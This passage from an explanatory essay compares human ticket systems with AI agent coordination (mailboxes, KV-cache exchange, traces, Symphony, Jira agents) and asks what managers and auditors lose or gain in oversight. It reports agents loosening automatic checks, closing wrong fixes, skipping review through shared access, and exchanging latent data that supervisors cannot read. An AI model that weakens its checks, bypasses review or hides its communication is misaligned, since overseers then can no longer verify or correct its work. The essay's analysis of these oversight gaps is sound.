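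Ghumare explains that a server may answer a simple request with a message instead of creating a task. His sample programs keep tasks only in memory, but other systems store them more permanently. Pydantic, for example, provides one store for tasks in the standard format and another for the conversation in whatever form suits the agent.

Longer chains are harder to follow. If the bank's agent passes the question on to a card network's agent, the second hand-off gets a new identifier. In MuleSoft's version, the intermediary matches its own identifiers to the new ones, which the original client never sees. An auditor at the shop would see one task marked "working" and would need the bank's records to find out which agent was doing the work.

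### Model-internal data in place of text

All the forms so far leave some text, if only for a moment. Researchers have also built systems in which one agent passes its internal calculations directly to another. As a language model reads, each of its layers computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each piece of text. The model stores these in a KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that in an ordinary team, the first agent writes an answer, the second reads it from the beginning, and the first agent's internal representations are lost. In a system called LatentMAS, the first agent passes on its whole cache instead, and the second continues as if it had done the earlier calculations itself.

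Sending internal model data between agents is simplest when both run the same model, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to that case. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists systems that send averaged word representations, the outputs of a model's last layer, or caches converted for a different model. It proposes sending the cache of a single layer to reduce the data sent.

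Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, note that the method leaves no transcript a person could read directly. They tested whether the cache carries information by showing the sending agent four made-up pairs of names and code words, and the receiving agent only a question about one pair. With the correct cache, a receiver running Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that lacked the relevant pairs, it got about a quarter right, as expected from guessing.

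They also gave receivers the cache from a different question. About 64 per cent of the answers then matched the wrong question's pairs, compared with 21 to 23 per cent in the control condition. The receiver used the cache even when it was misleading, and a supervisor had no message in which to spot the mix-up.

Swapping the caches made almost no difference on standard mathematics and science questions, which the receiver could solve alone. For the Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 2.8 percentage points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had reported. So the cache mattered most when the sender knew something the receiver did not, which is also when an overseer would most want to read the exchange. The experiments used laboratory systems with fairly small models, and they are not evidence that companies already run their payment services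 this way.

| Form of coordination | What the system stores | Where, and for how long | Who writes it | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages (Claude Code teams) | Text between agents | Mailbox files on the user's computer, in a folder that the program removes when the session ends | The sending agent, through the program | Yes, on that computer |
| Shared task list (Claude Code teams) | Tasks, states and dependencies | The same computer, under the retention setting for transcripts | The lead and its teammates | Yes, on that computer |
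| Lock files (Carlini) | The name of a claimed task | A project folder until the agent deletes the file, then git's history | The agent that claims the task | Yes, with access to the project |
| Orchestrator's state | Results so far and what comes next | A context window or a program's memory, until the software summarises it or the program ends | The orchestrator | Only if something displays or saves it |
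| A2A task | State, results and some messages | The receiving agent's server, for as long as its operator decides | The receiving agent | Yes, with permission from that server |
| Model-internal data | Large arrays of numbers | Usually the memory of the machine that runs the models, during the run | The sending model | Not directly |

### Three outcomes for the artifact

Three different things can happen to a coordination artifact such as a ticket, and "disappearance" doesn't describe them all. They call for different remedies.

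The shared record sometimes disappears. When agents coordinate through a cache or a program's variables, there may be nothing left afterwards to show that the shop had an unsolved payment fault at 10:00. An overseer who wants to know about it has to have the system produce a record for that purpose.

In other cases the shared record still exists, but only agents use it. Carlini's lock files and Claude Code's task lists are lasting records with an agreed procedure, so they would count as coordination mechanisms in Schmidt and Simone's sense. Agents depend on these records, so they have some reason to keep them accurate. But a manager no longer sees the record in passing, because she doesn't walk by it on her way to a meeting or open it to plan her own day. To see it, she needs to know the file exists, have access to it, and look before someone deletes it.

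The artifact can also remain on a board that people read, with agents writing the entries. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people and agents working in shared threads, where the agents sort feedback, write code, review changes and report status while people set the goals and review the output. A manager would notice little difference, and the board might well be tidier. But Nadia kept her ticket accurate partly because her colleagues worked from it. An error on the board will still disrupt the work if the agents take their next task from it. If they instead coordinate through private messages and update the board afterwards, the board is only a report on the work and can be wrong for weeks without delaying it.

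### The payment fault again, with agents exchanging messages

Suppose the shop now gives the fault to a team of agents that use mailboxes and a local task list, and nobody opens a ticket. Nadia starts the session and approves the routine commands in advance to avoid constant interruptions.

| Step | What the agents do | What happens to the oversight functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | A monitoring agent finds two charges for one order and messages the lead, which adds a task to the list | Seeing outstanding work vanishes for the manager, who has no queue to look at. Reordering weakens, since only Nadia can do it |
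| Diagnosed | An agent called "investigator" finds the cause and messages the agent that will write the fix | Finding the owner weakens, because the name belongs to a session that ends that day. Learning the reasons weakens for later readers when the program removes the mailboxes |
| Fixed | An agent called "coder" submits a plan, receives automatic approval and changes the code | Confirming authorisation weakens. There is an approval, but nobody considered the plan |
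| Reviewed | An agent called "reviewer" reads the change and replies that it is correct | The second check weakens. The reviewer may be the same model working from the same description, and nobody asks Owen's question about cancelled orders |
| Released | An agent with access to the live system releases the change 25 minutes after the first message | Confirming authorisation and stopping the work vanish, unless the release system itself insists on a named person's approval |
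| Months later | The program deletes the local files when the retention period ends | Finding patterns over time vanishes, because no lasting case number connects this fault with similar ones |

The customers are better off with the agents if the fix is right. With tickets, some would have kept paying twice until mid-afternoon. But part of that delay gave people time to intervene. The change waited for Owen and then for Ruth, and during those hours the manager could also have looked at the queue and asked a question. Nadia can interrupt the agents at any moment, but she has to be watching during the 25 minutes they take to make the change.

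An auditor who asks for the ticket behind this change will find that the authorisation is missing. Nobody designed the manager's glance at the queue or Owen's knowledge of refunds as a control, so no similar test will reveal their loss.

### Where agents leave more evidence

In other respects, agents leave a much fuller record than people do. Nadia spent more than two hours on her diagnosis and wrote two sentences about it. If she asked a colleague for advice in the corridor, the company has no record of it. An agent has to ask questions in messages and act through commands, and software can save all of these as a trace, a time-ordered log of the agent's model calls, tool calls, messages and results. Cursor logged every message, system action and command output from its coding agents with the time, and could replay whole sessions.

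Compared with a ticket, the agents' record adds the most information about the reasons for a change and about patterns over time. When Carlini's agents were stuck on a bug, they often kept a running document of failed approaches, and Nadia's ticket doesn't include those. Git also recorded when each lock appeared and disappeared. An analyst could use those entries for process mining without relying on anyone to remember to update a status.

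However, someone has to decide to keep this evidence and store it where an overseer can get at it. Carlini's program saved every session's output to a file, while Claude Code's transcripts stay on one user's computer for a limited time. The volume is also a problem. The compiler agents generated 140 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 7,000 hours to read them, or nearly four working years. Cursor's engineers reviewed some of their logs by hand and used their own AI product to search the rest for patterns.

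## The view that tickets were overhead and machine logs show more

Some people argue that organisations may be able to stop using tickets if agents leave a fuller record of their work than people do. They say that tickets existed because of constraints that agents are now removing, that tickets were often wrong, and that an agent's trace gives an overseer more information.

### Tickets as a cost of the hand-off

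Karri Saarinen runs Linear, a company that sells a ticket system to software teams. He made the case against tickets in Linear's *Issue tracking is dead*, which accompanied the launch of the company's own AI agent in late March 2026 (Sawers, 2026, *‘Issue tracking is dead’*).

Saarinen's argument starts from the hand-off between a product manager, who worked out what the product needed, and the engineers who picked up the work later. Engineering time was scarce, so each job waited in the system while people set priorities and negotiated. Companies came to think that a system was more advanced if it could handle more procedure, until "the process became the work". Saarinen expects agents to bring planning, coding and review much closer together, so fewer jobs would wait and fewer people would pass them on. In the payment example, the manager moved the ticket to the top of the queue because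 Nadia could only do one job at a time. If an agent can start on every fault as it arrives, nobody has to put the faults in order.

Queues also fill up with useless tickets. In an earlier interview with the outlet Runtime, which The Stack published, Saarinen mentioned customers who thought half their backlog might be duplicates but could not tell which half.

Linear reports that more than 75 per cent of its enterprise workspaces have coding agents installed, that the volume of work agents completed grew fivefold in three months, and that agents wrote nearly a quarter of new issues, its word for tickets. These are the company's own figures, and it sells agents. They are also weaker evidence than the title suggests. An installed agent may do very little, and a fivefold rise from an unstated starting point could be large or small. And if agents write nearly a quarter of new tickets, tickets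 are still in use.

Linear's later usage data make the title harder to defend. Qi (2026) reports in *How teams build* that engineers spent an average of 75 minutes a month creating, sorting, assigning, updating and commenting on issues in June 2025, and 87 minutes a year later. Qi suggests that more work needs more coordination, and that agents increasingly act on what people write in issues. The data cover only Linear's customers. But 87 minutes is less than one per cent of a working month, so if tickets were a heavy burden for these engineers, most of that burden must have come from something other than handling issues, such as meetings or waiting.

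Saarinen also wants to keep a shared record. He wants people and agents to work from one system that holds customer feedback, plans, decisions and code, sends each job to the right person or agent, and escalates when necessary. In December 2026, Linear (2026) added documents where teams can record technical decisions next to the project they concern. It also added a summary of every change an automation makes and every message it sends. So Linear wants to stop using tickets to pass work between people, but keep much of the information an overseer would look for in them.

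### What the records left out

However much effort tickets take, they would be worth it if overseers could rely on them. Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, compared bug records at Microsoft with what had actually happened. They studied ten bugs that product teams had recently closed, nine chosen at random and one suggested by a customer-support engineer. Starting from each closed record, they interviewed the people who had last worked on the bug, collected the emails and documents those people mentioned, and followed each lead back to the bug's discovery. They interviewed 26 people in all.

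They wrote four versions of each bug's history, with each version based on more evidence or a closer reading than the one before. Their event counts for the ten bugs add up as follows.

| Evidence behind the history | Events found |
|---|---|
| The bug record, as software could extract it | 103 |
| The same, plus emails and other electronic records, as software could extract them | 315 |
| All of these, with a person working out the connections | 519 |
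| All of these, plus interviews with the people involved | 617 |

The bug records alone yielded one event in six. Three complicated bugs account for most of the events, but even for the other seven bugs, the records yielded slightly less than half of the events. Aranda and Venolia judged the record wrong or misleading in seven cases and incomplete in all ten. One team had solved its bug before anybody created the record. Two other records stayed open long after the repair because the person responsible forgot to close them.

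They then surveyed 1,500 Microsoft developers, testers and program managers about the last bug each had helped to close, and 110 replied. The person named as the owner was driving the repair in only 34 per cent of cases, and had nothing to do with it in 11 per cent. The root cause was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 26 per cent of the records. When the repair had changed the code, 23 per cent of records had no link to the change. With so few replies the percentages are rough, but they agree with the ten histories. A manager relying on these records would often have found the wrong person or no explanation.

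Aranda and Venolia thought the problem might be smaller where people communicate electronically and keep everything, as some open-source projects do. AI agents fit that description better than any office does, because they can't talk in person. Supporters of traces can therefore argue that the worst gaps in the old records came from human conversation, and that agents will not leave such gaps.

The study is also a warning to them, because it was aimed at researchers who used software to reconstruct teamwork from electronic records, and a trace is an electronic record. Even with every email and document they could find, Aranda and Venolia still missed important details in nine of the ten cases. They found that questions about why people had done something were probably the hardest to answer without asking those people. In It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2021), a reviewer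 of software research says that since reading the study they have checked whether papers based on mined data consider what the data did not capture. An overseer could likewise consider what a trace did not capture.

### Who does the work and who benefits

Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, offers a better explanation for the bad records than carelessness, which Aranda and Venolia did not blame. He argues that shared systems fail when some people have to do extra work for them and other people get the benefit.

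Grudin's simplest example is a program that schedules meetings by searching everyone's electronic calendar for a free hour. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the staff have to keep calendars they would not otherwise use. Many don't, so the program treats them as free all week and books meetings over their other commitments. Grudin saw the same disparity in project management software, where the manager gets the overview and everyone else has to enter the information.

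In one such system, an employee who reported a priority problem received automatic requests for progress reports, which would go to the chief executive, so employees stopped reporting these problems. When the system detected that they had stopped using it and alerted the administrator, they wrote programs that periodically opened files and changed the dates. This passed the monitor's checks but left the records worthless, and the company eventually withdrew the system.

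A shared record can fail even when it would benefit everyone. Grudin points out in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* that if others keep a shared database up to date, each person does best by reading it without adding to it. If everyone reasons this way, the database will soon have nothing in it to read.

Grudin's preferred remedy was to ensure that every user of a system benefits directly, and to minimize the extra work. This explains why the designers at Foss Electric kept their bug binder current. It is also the best argument for traces, because the software that runs an agent can record each step as it happens, so nobody has to stop work to describe it. An engineer who hates tickets has no reason to neglect the trace, and the agent usually has no form to fill in.

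Some of the work remains, however, because somebody has to switch the recording on, pay for the storage and protect any customer data in it. Developers will do this for the traces they need to find bugs, but they have less reason to keep details that only an auditor would want.

### What a trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard formats for the data programs emit about their own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover AI agents. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation with a name, a start and an end. A span can have a parent, the larger operation it belongs to, so the trace forms a tree.

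Three kinds of span matter most here. An "invoke_agent" span covers an agent's whole run, a "chat" span covers one call to the language model, and an "execute_tool" span covers one use of a tool, such as a search or a test. Spans can carry attributes such as the agent's name and version, the model, the number of tokens, an error code, and a conversation identifier.

Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, advises developers to have the calling agent record the "invoke_agent" span when it hands a task to another agent. The called agent then records its own steps under its own name, so a reader of the trace can see where the hand-off took place.

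Suppose the lead agent in the payment example calls the other agents one after another. Part of the trace might look like this (the times and figures are invented).

| Span | Parent | Name | Start | Duration | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | invoke_agent lead | 09:05:00 | 25 min 20 s | Agent version 2.1 |
| 2 | 1 | invoke_agent investigator | 09:05:30 | 8 min 40 s | |
| 3 | 2 | execute_tool search_payment_log | 09:06:10 | 12 s | |
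| 4 | 2 | chat model-a | 09:06:25 | 50 s | 41,000 tokens in, 900 out |
| 5 | 1 | invoke_agent coder | 09:14:30 | 13 min | |
| 6 | 5 | execute_tool edit_file | 09:17:05 | 1 s | |
| 7 | 5 | execute_tool run_tests | 09:17:10 | 3 min 30 s | Ended in an error |
| 8 | 5 | execute_tool edit_file | 09:22:40 | 1 s | |
| 9 | 5 | execute_tool run_tests | 09:22:45 | 3 min 35 s | |
| 10 | 1 | invoke_agent reviewer | 09:28:20 | 45 s | |
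| 11 | 10 | chat model-a | 09:28:22 | 40 s | 6,200 tokens in, 60 out |
| 12 | 1 | execute_tool release_change | 09:30:00 | 20 s | |

The parent column shows who called whom. Spans 6 to 9 belong to the coder, whose first attempt failed the tests and whose second apparently passed. The reviewer called the model once and used no tools, so it ran no tests, opened no files, and judged the change only from what the lead had sent. The lead released the change less than a minute after the review ended.

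The table has no column for message text because the recording omits it by default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that prompts, tool arguments and tool results can contain sensitive data, so a developer has to choose to record them. Otherwise, an overseer knows that the coder edited a file at 09:17 but not which file or what changed in it.

Traces also differ between products. According to OpenTelemetry, Microsoft's VS Code Copilot exports full traces. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex export log events and measurements, and Claude Code's traces are still in beta. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still in development, without an official release. A company that builds its audits on today's attribute names may have to revise those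 audits.

### Which oversight functions improve

Traces are better than tickets for finding patterns over time. Each span already records the step, actor and exact times that process mining needs. Someone at the shop could count how often reviewers approve a change without running anything, or how often a second attempt follows a failed test. People filling in tickets almost never record either. But the conversation identifier covers only one session, so an analyst would still need something like a ticket number to connect this fault with a similar one next year.

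The trace also gives better evidence about the second check. Owen's approval on a ticket looks the same whether he studied the change for an hour or glanced at it, but the trace shows that the reviewer took 45 seconds and made one model call. These details don't prove that the review was bad, since a model can read a short change very quickly. An overseer can use them to decide which reviews to look at again, although the better record doesn't improve the check itself.

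If message capture is on, a trace can include the explanations agents gave each other for a change, as well as their failed attempts. Nadia's two sentences would be quicker to read and would cover what she considered important. It would take experiments to find out whether people can reliably work out from a long trace why an agent did something.

Each step in a log can carry the name of the agent that performed it, which is far more reliable than the owner field at Microsoft. But finding the person responsible becomes harder, because a manager can't learn from an agent's name who must answer for the payment service on Monday.

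A manager who wants to see outstanding work is worse off with a trace alone than with tickets. A fault that no agent has started on produces no span, so the trace omits the jobs that are waiting. A trace can't stop or reorder work either, although other software can combine a live view with controls. Linear's *Stacked pull requests* (2026) describes a display in which people can follow an agent's code changes as it works, catch a mistake and send new instructions. Administrators can also set a spending limit, which tickets never let them do, and further AI use that draws on the company's credits pauses once the limit is reached.

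### The objection about authority and reasons

Span 12 in the sample trace records that the lead released the change at 09:30. An auditor would want to know whether anyone had allowed the lead to release it. The trace doesn't show this, and adding more detail about the release wouldn't show it either.

*The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a TinyFish newsletter article, objects that the OpenTelemetry conventions identify the software that ran but have no attribute for who authorised the agent to act, whether a policy permitted a particular tool call, or whether a person approved it. TinyFish concludes that the conventions assume a reader who is looking for bugs. An auditor who uses a trace that follows them therefore sees only what the debugging data happens to show.

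Supporters of traces can reply that authority can be logged too. TinyFish itself wants traces to include authorisation records and evidence of approval. In the payment example, the release system could be set to run only after Ruth had approved the change, and then to record a span with her name, the time and an identifier for the exact version she had seen. An auditor could compare that identifier with the version that went live, which is a more precise test than matching a signature to a ticket.

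This reply is right, but most of the protection would come from the release system blocking the release until Ruth approves it. A company that only added an "approved" attribute could fill its traces with approvals that nobody had given. For example, Claude Code's automatic approvals of teammates' plans would look valid in that field. Logging an approval is useful once somebody has decided who must give it and has made it impossible to proceed without it.

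Reasons are harder to log because many of them come from people. Saarinen expects people to spend more of their time on intent and judgment while agents carry out the work. A team may decide in a meeting to repair the payment fault before refunding anyone, and no span will record why. Aranda and Venolia found gaps of this kind in Microsoft's records. Linear's answer is to have teams write down their decisions where agents can read them. That is extra work, and Grudin would ask who benefits. The people who write down the decisions might, since an agent unaware of the decision may start issuing refunds the same morning. They have much less reason to record why they rejected the alternatives, because agents can work without that information, though an investigator may need it a year later.

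## The view that agents should work on the boards people already read

Unlike a trace, a ticket board lists jobs that nobody has started and can let people reorder work by moving tickets. Some companies therefore have agents take tickets from the same board as people and return the results there for review.

### The case for a shared board

People keep a record accurate when they work from it, as the designers at Foss Electric did with their binder. If agents take their tasks from the board, a missing ticket leaves a job undone and a wrong one sends an agent to the wrong job. Somebody will then want to correct the board, which also gives the manager a more accurate overview. She doesn't need a new tool or access to files on Nadia's computer.

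A board also helps the people who run the agents. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that most OpenAI engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, at once. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what and had to keep nudging stalled ones.

Atlassian, which makes the ticket system Jira, argues that agent sessions must not disappear into terminals and disconnected logs. It wants teams to see what happened, who reviewed it and which ticket started it. Atlassian has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI's engineers reached a similar one using a board from Linear, a separate company that had declared issue tracking dead.

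### How Symphony runs agents from a board

The engineers' solution was Symphony, an orchestrator that OpenAI published in April 2026, mainly as a written specification. A team can have a coding agent build its own version from the specification. Symphony is designed to keep an agent running for every open ticket. With the default settings, it would handle the payment fault like this.

1. Polling. Every 30 seconds, Symphony asks Linear for the tickets in the states "Todo" and "In Progress". It sorts them by priority and then by age, and starts agents until ten are running. If there is a free place, the ticket opened at 09:05 has an agent within about half a minute.
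2. Workspace. Symphony creates a separate folder for the ticket and starts the agent there. It keeps the folder between attempts, so a later agent can continue from the same files.
3. Blocked tasks. A ticket in "Todo" waits until every ticket that blocks it is closed. The finance department's wish to check the amounts before anyone refunds a customer could be a ticket that blocks the refunds.
4. Retries. If the agent crashes, Symphony tries again after 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, and so on up to five minutes. The wait before retry *n* is 10 × 2^(*n* − 1) seconds until it reaches that limit. Symphony also stops and retries an agent that has shown no activity for five minutes.
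5. Stopping. At each poll, Symphony checks the state of every ticket that has a running agent. If the manager has cancelled the ticket, Symphony stops the agent and deletes the folder. If she has moved it to a state that is neither active nor final, Symphony stops the agent but keeps the folder.
6. Hand-off. When the agent has finished, it moves the ticket to a state such as "Human Review". This is not one of the active states, so the agent stops. Owen can read the change and, if he is dissatisfied, move the ticket back to "In Progress", and an agent will resume in the same folder.

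The manager can again see the waiting jobs and stop one by moving a ticket. She lost these abilities when the agents used mailboxes and a local task list, and the tool at Tool Corp. could not reliably provide both.

Her control still has limits. Priority affects only tickets waiting for a free place, so raising it won't speed up a job that has already started. If Symphony can't reach Linear to check the tickets, it leaves the agents running and tries again at the next poll. Stopping an agent doesn't undo a change it has already released.

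Agents at OpenAI can also add tickets, either by breaking a plan into a tree of them or by filing one when they notice a problem outside their current task. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that people can evaluate and schedule these tickets later, and that agents pick up many of them. If a new ticket starts in a backlog, somebody has to move it before work begins. But if it starts in "Todo", an agent may take it within 30 seconds, and the company loses the point at which someone decides whether to do the work, as Tool Corp. did when developers began assigning problems to themselves.

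### What the specification leaves off the board

Symphony itself normally only reads the board. The agents move the tickets, write the comments and link the pull requests, following instructions in a file called WORKFLOW.md. At OpenAI, these include marking a ticket "In Progress" so that the product manager knows about it. People already followed these steps, but nobody had written them down. The written version is easier to inspect, and because teams keep the file with their code, an auditor can see when someone changed it.

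However, Symphony hardly depends on that update. It treats both "Todo" and "In Progress" as active states, and keeps its own list of claimed tickets so that it doesn't start two agents on the same one. If an agent doesn't move its ticket, the work goes ahead while the board still shows the job as waiting. The product manager needs the entry to be right but the agents can work without it, so the disparity Grudin described exists even on a board that agents use.

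Symphony keeps its list of claimed tickets in memory, along with the running sessions, the retry queue and the token count. A ticket marked "In Progress" may therefore have an agent that is working, or one that has crashed five times and is waiting to retry. After a restart, Symphony works out what to do from the board and the folders, without a database, so the count of failed attempts is presumably lost unless a log contains it.

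The specification does require logs. Entries about a ticket must include the ticket's identifier, and entries about an agent's session must include the session's identifier. But each team decides where the logs go. A status display that people can read is optional, and Symphony has to work correctly without one. This is sensible engineering, since a broken display shouldn't stop the work. But a display can then be missing or wrong for a long time and affect only the people who rely on it.

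Teams also choose their own approval policy. One example in the specification automatically approves every command and file change during a session. "Human Review" is a convention in the workflow, and Symphony doesn't enforce it. OpenAI gives its agents a tool that can send any request to Linear using Symphony's access. Unless Linear or the code repository blocks this, an agent could move its ticket past the review. The ticket's history might not show which agent did so, because they would all be using the same access.

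### More merged code and less steering

On some teams at OpenAI, the number of merged pull requests rose by 500 per cent in the first three weeks. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't give the starting numbers or say how many teams saw this rise, and these were probably the most successful ones. Some of the additional code may also be worth less than what came before, because engineers began to try speculative ideas when an attempt took them almost no effort, although they kept only the promising results. The figure is good evidence that people can give agents a lot of work through a board, but it doesn't show whether anyone oversaw the work better.

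Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that they lost the ability to correct an agent midway when their engineers stopped watching individual sessions and began assigning work by ticket. Sometimes an agent "completely missed the mark". They responded by improving the tests, the documentation and the agents' instructions so that the next attempt would go better. They still work directly with an agent on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgment.

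The specification explains part of this loss. Symphony sends the agent the full ticket at the start of a session, which can run for up to 20 turns of up to an hour each. On later turns it sends only brief guidance to continue. Suppose the manager adds "do not touch the refund code" to the ticket's description at 09:20. The agent may not find out unless it rereads the ticket. To make sure it sees the change, the manager has to stop it and start again with the new text. A developer like Nadia would probably have noticed the edit, or the manager could have told her in person.

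The board also became less detailed. Early versions of the system used Codex only to implement tasks, but OpenAI found it too limiting to treat agents as fixed steps in a procedure and began giving them objectives instead. One ticket may now produce several pull requests or none, and may cover much more work than before. A manager who sees ten tickets marked "In Progress" therefore knows less about what is happening than when each ticket was a single repair.

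### Coordination through the visible work

Symphony's agents rarely need to send each other messages, because changing a ticket is enough to start or stop work. CSCW researchers have studied a similar arrangement among people, called stigmergic coordination. *Socio-technical Affordances for Stigmergic Coordination Implemented in MIDST* (Crowston, Saltz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as coordination based on signals from the shared work. The idea comes from insects. When an ant finds food, it leaves a scent trail that other ants follow without any direct exchange.

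The researchers found the human version in open-source software, where volunteers who rarely meet write programs together. In *Coordination without discussion*, Bolici, Howison and Crowston examined 103 tasks from two chat-program projects. Developers had completed 83 of them alone, leaving 20 that needed coordination. For 14 of those 20, the public archives contained no discussion between the developers. Their 2015 paper, *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams*, gives examples from the projects. In one, a developer posted a fix for two bugs, another posted a better version a few days later, and the lead developer thanked him and closed the report.

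The researchers did not have the developers' private chats, so some of the 14 tasks may have involved conversations they could not see. They also point out that purely stigmergic coordination would leave no record of the coordination at all. An overseer can see that one change followed another but has to guess why.

Crowston and colleagues propose three conditions that make this kind of coordination possible:

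- Visibility. Others can see the work and the state it is in.
- Genre. Each contribution is of a recognisable kind, such as a bug report or a review, so people know what to do with it. The status of a task is a genre in this sense, because "validate" calls for different work from "to do".
- Combinability. People can fit one contribution together with the others without much repair. Open-source developers help by making small changes and by never leaving the program in a state where it won't run.

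To test the idea, Crowston, Saltz and colleagues built MIDST, a data analysis tool that includes a status board. *Evaluating MIDST, A System to Support Stigmergic Team Coordination* (2021) compares 24 student teams that had the tool with 16 that used ordinary software. In the first project meetings the researchers observed, teams with MIDST spent less time on status updates and planning, and more on analysis. The researchers did not assign students at random, and they call the results indicative.

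Six of the 18 face-to-face teams that had MIDST hardly used it. The tool had bugs, but Crowston and colleagues also suspect that these students were not in the habit of sharing code or following each other's progress. Team members need longer to agree on what a board's entries mean than to install the board.

### Which of these conditions hold for agents

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, comments and task queues as places where agents can coordinate this way. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes a company that relied on this method almost completely. About 30 agents maintained a program that applies security patches. They ran on a schedule and used GitHub as their shared board, with no orchestrator. Between runs, context survived only in issue and pull request discussions. Merged pull requests rose from 2.2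 to about 35 a day as the company introduced the agents.

Overseers can follow these agents' work at least as well as they could follow people's, because the agents had no other way to pass anything on. They can't see work that an agent has not yet published, just as they can't see a developer's unfinished code.

Combinability mostly holds as well. The company added a queue that retested each change before merging it, and the queue rejected 29 faulty changes from agents. It merged the rest, though some later turned out to be wrong.

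Genre is the condition that may not hold. Crowston and colleagues stress that genres depend on conventions that community members learn gradually. An agent gets its conventions from its training and from instructions such as WORKFLOW.md. It will easily recognise a bug report, but it may disagree with the manager who reads the board about when a bug is "fixed".

Even if all three conditions hold, it doesn't follow that people should be able to read the agents' board. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) also takes stigmergy as its model and reaches the opposite conclusion. It considers natural language a lossy medium and proposes that agents give up natural-language pull requests and take their cues from the code repository itself, as ants follow a scent trail. Agents might coordinate very well this way, but a manager would see even less than she does with Symphony. So stigmergy explains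 how agents can work from a board, but the reason to write that board in plain language is that people need to oversee the work. A company that keeps its board readable for this reason may lose some efficiency.

### Agents in Jira

Atlassian has built agents into its ticket system, Jira. It opened a public test of the feature on 25 February 2026, as TechInformed reported, and later made it generally available.

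A user can assign a ticket to an agent as she would to a colleague, mention the agent in a comment, or set the workflow to start the agent when a ticket reaches a certain status. Atlassian says the comments record what someone asked, what the agent suggested and what the team decided. This preserves some of the reasons for a decision and gives people a place to ask for another attempt. Agents from other companies can take part too. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for example, can accept a Jira ticket, work on it in the background and open a pull request for review.

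Jira also has a view that groups agent sessions by whether they are stuck, waiting for review, or complete. A manager could use it to find an agent that had stopped making progress, even if its ticket was still marked "In Progress". Symphony has a comparable display, but it is optional.

The two designs also treat identity differently. Symphony's specification lets each team decide what agents may do. In October 2026, Atlassian announced a protocol under which administrators give each agent an identity with defined authority and scope (Dotson, 2026, *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work*). If the protocol works as described, a ticket's history could show which agent made a change and whether it had permission, but it would not show which person is responsible for the result.

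Atlassian promises that Jira logs every agent action with "a full audit trail", but an auditor would want to test the company's claim about its own product. She could have an agent make a change and reverse it, then see whether both steps appear in the log. She would also need to check how much of an outside agent's work reaches Jira, since Jira's log doesn't necessarily cover what Copilot did in its own environment.

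### When a familiar board means something different

A manager who has read ticket boards for ten years has learned what a long queue or a closed ticket usually means. If agents start writing the entries, the board will look the same, and she may keep reading it as she always has. This can mislead her even if the agents misreport nothing. Jiang and Lysenko's 15 days of data contain several examples.

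| Entry on the board | What it usually means on a human team | What happened with the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of open issues | How many faults users and colleagues have run into | Agents filed 95 per cent of the 704 new issues. The number open rose to 323 as they searched for bugs, then fell to about 140 |
| "Fixed", and not reopened | The repair worked | At least 25 of 450 fixes were wrong, and nobody reopened any of those issues |
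| "Approved" | A colleague considered the change | One reviewer approved 502 pull requests without requesting a change |
| "Checks passed" | The change met the same tests as last week's | Agents wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic checks, and 7 of the agents' changes loosened them |

A manager who judged repairs by the number of reopened tickets would have counted no failures. Bug-hunting agents found most of the wrong fixes within a day, but seven reached users unrepaired. All 502 approvals came from a person, so an auditor who tested for authorisation would probably have been satisfied. But the approvals averaged more than 30 a day, and Jiang and Lysenko themselves doubt that the reviews were effective.

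These figures come from one company in the weeks when it was introducing agents, and they include no comparison with people doing the same work. Human developers also get fixes wrong, and the 5.6 per cent may be no worse than their rate. The table shows only that the old ways of reading a board can fail, and a manager can't tell from the board when they have failed.

Supporters of the shared board can reply that its entries never had a fixed meaning. The owner named on a Microsoft bug record, for example, was often not the person driving the repair. Teams learned to allow for such discrepancies and can do the same with agents. They can also write down what the entries now mean, which is easier with agents because an agent's instructions are in a file. At Jiang and Lysenko's company, the maintainer controlled that file and made all 16 changes to it.

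A team can also let events set a status. In MIDST, opening a task for the first time automatically moved it to "in progress", so nobody had to remember to update it. And a manager can count something more meaningful than closed tickets. Jiang and Lysenko propose counting only fixes that have reached users and still look correct after, say, two weeks, with a person deciding how serious each fault was. Of the 450 fixed issues, 425 reached users, and seven of those contained a known error, which leaves at most 418 that would count.

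This reply is persuasive for entries that affect the next step. If one of Symphony's agents moves an unfinished job to "Human Review", it goes to Owen, who will probably notice. A mistaken "Done" is more dangerous. If an agent closes the payment ticket too early, Symphony deletes the folder, stops looking for work on the fault and lets any tickets waiting for it begin. If one of those jobs fails, someone may notice the mistake. Otherwise, no agent has a reason to return to the ticket, and the manager sees one fewer urgent job. Before relying on that entry, she needs confirmation from a source other than the agent that wrote it, such as the payment system's record of duplicate charges.

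## The view that oversight needs records kept independently of the agents

The payment system's count of duplicate charges is useful to the manager because the agent that closed the ticket didn't produce it. Auditors, regulators and some governance researchers would apply the same principle to everything an agent does. They think a record used to hold someone to account should not depend on the party it describes.

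### Why agents should not keep the only record

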